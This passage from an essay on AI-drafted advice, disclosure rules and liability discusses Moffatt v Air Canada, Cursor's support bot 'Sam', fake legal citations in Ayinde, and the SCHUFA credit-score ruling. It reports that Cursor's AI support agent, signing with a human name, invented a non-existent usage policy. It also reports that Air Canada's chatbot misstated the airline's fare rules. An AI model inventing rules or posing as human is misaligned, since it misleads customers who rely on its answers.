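The best argument for exempting reviewed advice is that a careful reviewer adopts the advice as their own, so a notice could make the recipient distrust sound advice. The European Commission also warns of "banner blindness", where people see a notice so often that they stop paying attention to it.

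The exemption also gives a newspaper a reason to pay an editor to check AI-written articles, much as California's exemption encourages clinics to read their drafts. A general duty to label private messages would be hard to enforce, because an authority would have to find out how someone wrote an email that only two people had seen.

However, a review protects the recipient only if it finds the errors, and the physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed most of the errors in their AI drafts. The organisation that benefits from the exemption is also the first to judge whether its review was good enough. For published text, it at least has the Commission's definition to follow and outsiders can check the result, but a private recipient often can't check what they receive.

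The exemption for relayed advice also fits badly with the rule's purpose. The Commission says people should know when they are dealing with AI so that they can avoid relying on it too much. But the savings-bank customers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues followed advice more readily when a banker had worked with the AI. If people generally respond this way, Article 50 requires a notice when a chatbot answers them directly but not when a trusted person relays its answer, which makes them more likely to follow it.

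The Commission's strict definition of review justifies the exemption for published text reasonably well. The case for exempting private advice on health, money or legal rights is weaker, because nobody has to review the answer before passing it on. Extending Utah's duty to these messages would be a modest improvement. A client who asked the pension adviser's employee whether AI had written his email would then be entitled to a truthful answer, including whether he had checked it. Honest advisers would lose little, and most messages would need no label. The firm would have to keep some record of how its staff used AI, because the employee might have left by the time the client asked. The duty would not help clients who never thought to ask, so a firm that routinely sends AI-drafted advice should also tell clients this when they sign up.

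## Who was held responsible for wrong advice

Article 50 and similar laws govern what a sender must tell the recipient about AI, but not who pays when the advice is wrong. Courts have mostly decided that using rules older than ChatGPT. In Canada a tribunal made an airline pay for its chatbot's mistake, and in England judges held lawyers responsible for citing court cases that did not exist. The EU's highest court examined the responsibility of a supplier, an agency that calculates credit scores for banks. A fourth dispute, over a software company's support agent called Sam, ended with a public apology.

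### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounted for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the discount was not available after the trip.

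Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, applied for the discount within a week and later sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link, and the airline did not refund the difference.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the dispute as a small claim under the law of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

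Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

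Nothing in the ruling suggests that Moffatt took the chatbot for a person, and Rivers still found it reasonable to rely on its answer. A company therefore can't assume that customers bear the risk of errors once they know they are talking to software.

Rivers ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. The ticket prices listed in the ruling add up to C$1,640.36, but he used a total of C$1,630.36, so Moffatt received C$10 too little.

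Air Canada might have done better with more evidence. It said that its terms protected it but did not supply the relevant terms. It also gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure, which came from a phone call with an employee.

The legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling "a low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling. Rivers did not explain what reasonable care for a chatbot would involve, such as whether testing its answers against the airline's fare rules would have been enough. Air Canada told him nothing about how the chatbot worked, and he did not consider how an airline and its software supplier should share a loss caused by wrong advice.

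### Cursor's support agent "Sam"

In April 2025, programmers who used Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between computers logged them out. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam". According to eWeek, the email said that Cursor worked with one device per subscription "as a core security feature". The company had no such policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that an AI system had written the email and invented the rule. A bug that affected slow connections seems to have caused the logouts, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

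The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised. He said the company had refunded the programmer who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails. Like Deloitte, which gave a partial refund, the company acted without a court order after an outsider exposed the error.

The human-sounding name probably made little difference to who was responsible. By Rivers's reasoning, a company is responsible for what its support service tells customers, whether or not a person wrote it.

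The name had more effect on what a customer could reasonably believe. Support staff normally know their employer's rules. They may misread a policy but rarely make one up, so a programmer who took Sam for an employee had good reason to treat the email as the company's position. If the signature had read "AI support assistant", she might have asked a person to confirm it.

Moffatt might have accepted the chatbot's answer anyway. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada employee by phone the same day, but there is no evidence that they discussed applying for the discount after the trip. Experiments have also found little sign that an AI label makes people read more carefully. The cancellations don't show whether customers objected to the AI or to the one-device limit, which would annoy any programmer who works on two machines, whoever announced it.

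The name most clearly affected how people felt afterwards. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, wrote that users hate "being tricked by a machine posing as a human", and others complained about the lack of transparency. Honesty also has a drawback. Sanketh Balakrishna, an engineering manager at the software company Datadog, told Goldman that his confidence might suffer if he knew the only support available was an AI system that sometimes made mistakes.

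### Lawyers who cited cases that did not exist

In the English case, nobody established whether AI was involved. Frederick Ayinde was suing the London borough of Haringey for not housing him while it reviewed his application for help. His barrister, Sarah Forey, was still in training. Her written argument cited five court decisions that did not exist, and gave one of them the reference number of a real case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during such a review, although the statute only says they "may".

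According to the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), Sunnelah Hussain, a paralegal at the law centre that had hired Forey, repeatedly asked her for copies of the cases that the council's solicitor could not find. Forey did not send any. Instead, she drafted a reply to the council that dismissed the mistakes as "cosmetic errors". Hussain's supervisor, the solicitor Victor Amadigwe, told Hussain to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send it, so the reply went out in the law centre's name.

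The council asked for its wasted legal costs. Forey told the judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, that she had taken one of the cases from her own list of research. He rejected her explanation and found that she had included the cases without caring whether they existed, but he could not determine whether she had used AI. He ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each and referred the matter to their regulators. Forey continued to deny using AI for legal research, though she later said she might have used AI summaries in her search results without realising they were AI summaries.

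Two senior judges then considered the lawyers' conduct together with a second case, Al-Haroun. Pinsent Masons explains that a solicitor in that case had not checked citations that came from AI research. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they would with a trainee's work. Lawyers therefore can't excuse a false citation by blaming the software or a colleague who supplied it.

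People without a lawyer have a similar duty. Keystone Law quotes a British trade mark appeal in which the decision-maker said that inventing citations could lead to sanctions "with or without the aid of generative artificial intelligence".

The source of a false citation can still affect the punishment, because it helps show what the lawyer knew. A lawyer is in contempt of court only if she knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The judges also said that a court should consider how promptly and truthfully she explained herself.

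The judges found that Hussain was not at fault in any way. Amadigwe had not deliberately misled the court, but they referred him to the Solicitors Regulation Authority, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*.

### A credit score that counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and seriously affect someone. If a bank employee signs each loan refusal, the bank can say that a person made the decision, and SCHUFA can say that it only supplied a score. If both are right, Article 22 does not protect the rejected applicant.

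In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the agency's argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, explains the CJEU's reasons. The German court that had asked for the ruling said a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the score in effect settled the application. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. They would lose that right if the score did not count as such a decision, because a bank that buys a score may not be able to explain how the agency calculated it.

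The ruling shifts responsibility from whoever signed the letter towards whoever produced the advice. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 falls on the credit agency "rather than just on the lender". The agency needs a legal basis for making automated decisions and can't refer every objector to the lender.

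According to Michalsons, the CJEU returned the case to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. The CJEU did not order anyone to pay compensation, and the dispute was not about whether a score was wrong. The CJEU accepted the German court's description of how banks use scores and did not measure this itself.

In a new dispute, someone would have to prove that a lender relied strongly on the score. The obvious evidence is how often the lender's decisions match it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling as covering banks whose staff take part in decisions but almost always follow the score. However, an employee's decision may match the score only because both are based on the same unpaid debts.

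A bank's refusal rate doesn't show how many decisions its applicants' scores changed. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, or 97%. If its employees would have approved 100 of them without seeing the scores, the scores changed at least 70 decisions. If the employees would have approved only 35, the scores may have changed as few as five.

A bank could tell these situations apart by having its employees record a verdict before they see the score, as the savings-bank advisers did in the study by Yang and colleagues. An investigator could also compare applicants just above and just below the bank's cut-off score. If their finances are nearly identical but their outcomes differ, the score probably determined the outcomes. A rule that employees need a manager's permission to approve an applicant with a low score, but not to refuse one, is also evidence of this.

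The CJEU's test depends on how much the human decision-maker actually contributes, but California's human-review exemption applies once a clinician has read and reviewed an AI draft, even if she would have approved almost anything. The CJEU's test probably would not help the patient who asked about ibuprofen, because general advice about a painkiller is unlikely to count as a decision about her under Article 22.

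### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a person who works with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures. The public blames the nearest human, who had only limited control, and continues to think well of the technology.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated aircraft. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, eventually so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the readings became valid again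 and the warning returned.

American news reports emphasised the pilots' confusion. A typical report didn't mention until its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes, but objects to explanations that leave out the people who designed, certified and maintained the system.

She also gives the Therac-25 as a counterexample. This radiation therapy machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and the blame fell on its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known the machine had malfunctioned unless a patient complained of pain. The public also learned of the accidents only after months of investigation, when the fault was already clear. Elish expects crumple zones to form more easily when an accident is publicized before the fault is clear.

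Someone who checks AI advice can be in the same position as the pilots. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends unsuitable medicines and people blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who handles 300 of an AI system's proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The paper argues that the reviewer's approvals are evidence that the oversight was badly designed, and that the organisation stays accountable.

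The table applies the idea to the four disputes.

| Dispute | Person closest to the error | That person's control | Who had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Moffatt, who received the advice | Could have followed the link | The airline |
| Cursor | None, since Sam was software | None | The company |
| Ayinde | Forey for the citations, Hussain for the email | Forey could have looked up each case; Hussain followed instructions | Forey, Amadigwe and the law centre |
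| SCHUFA | The bank employee who signs a refusal | Little, if the bank nearly always follows the score | The credit agency as well as the bank |

Hussain came closest to being a moral crumple zone. Her name was on the email about "cosmetic errors", and from the papers Ritchie had seen, she appeared to have written it. Internal emails and notes of phone calls later showed that Forey had drafted the email and Amadigwe had approved it.

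Forey fits the idea less well, because she chose the citations and could have checked them. But she said nobody had supervised her or checked her written work during the second half of her training, when she already had a busy practice. Her chambers disputed that she had lacked supervision. The judges warned that in future they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure their lawyers understood their duties when using AI.

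Air Canada blamed the chatbot instead of an employee, and suggested that Moffatt should have found the right page on its website. The CJEU's ruling in the SCHUFA case made it harder for a credit agency to avoid responsibility by saying that a bank employee made the final decision.

These disputes can't show that moral crumple zones are rare. Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and courts have more time than reporters to work out who did what. An employer can also discipline a reviewer without any court hearing about it. The physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues would be more likely to become moral crumple zones than anyone in the table. In a real hospital, a doctor who missed such an error would have signed the message, but someone else would have chosen the software and set her workload.

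### The case for a fixed signatory

American aviation law makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the autopilot does. Elish criticises this because the pilot alone is held responsible even though many people and machines now share control.

The rule has advantages, though. Everyone knows in advance who is responsible, and that person has a strong reason to be careful. Without such a rule, each person in a chain can blame another, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Haringey could claim its costs from the barrister who wrote the argument and the law centre that filed the case, without having to find out whether an LLM, a search engine or a muddled list had produced the false citations.

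A fixed signatory therefore helps recipients, who rarely know what happened inside an organisation. But the signatory should be able to prevent the error. A doctor can refuse to sign a bad draft, but she usually can't hire more doctors or replace the software, so the hospital should answer to the patient. The hospital can still examine whether the doctor was careless. The English courts treated the organisation's liability and the individual's fault as separate questions when they made the law centre pay and cleared its paralegal.

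*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) recommends strict liability, under which a company would have to pay for harm its AI agent caused even if it had taken reasonable care. This would rule out defences based on an agent's apparent independence, like the one Air Canada tried. Customers would not have to prove that a company had tested its chatbot badly, which is hard to do from outside. A careful company would sometimes pay for an error it could not reasonably have prevented, but it would still save money by making fewer errors.

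As of October 2026, no court had settled how to divide responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

### The records needed to answer a complaint

Suppose the doctor's message had wrongly told the patient that ibuprofen was safe with her tablets, and she became ill and complained. The hospital would need these records:

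| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Who or what wrote each draft, with the software version, its instructions and the patient information it used | Whether the error came from the LLM, the patient's chart or the doctor |
| The exact version that the reviewer saw | Whether the error was there to find or someone added it later |
| The reviewer's name, qualifications and authority to reject the draft | Whether she could have stopped the message |
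| When she opened and approved it, and how many others she handled that day | Whether she had enough time to check it |
| Every change between the first draft and the message sent | Who introduced the error, or noticed it and left it in |
| The message as the patient received it, including any source label | What the hospital told her, and about whose advice |

The number of messages matters because a record of only names and approval times could leave the doctor blamed for a failure she had little control over. She looks careless if she approved the draft in ten seconds, but if the hospital gave her 300 drafts to approve that day, its managers also have to explain her workload.

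The hospital should also keep totals for all reviewers, such as how often they reject a draft or change its medical content. One quick approval may be a lapse, but if reviewers almost never change anything, that suggests the strong reliance that mattered in the SCHUFA case. The drafts may also just be good. The hospital could tell which by independently checking a sample of approved messages.

Software should make these records as the work happens. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* warns against relying on an AI agent's explanation of what it did, because the agent produces that explanation afterwards. People's memories are also unreliable. Ritchie understood Forey to say that she kept paper copies of cases in a box, but Forey later denied ever keeping such copies and doubted that she had said so. Conversations outside the software need written notes, like those that helped clear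 Hussain.

Staff must also preserve the records once someone complains. Less than three weeks after Ritchie's hearing, a senior member of Forey's chambers advised her to delete her list of cases and use a recognised legal search engine. She did, so she could not show the senior judges the list or explain where its false citations had come from.
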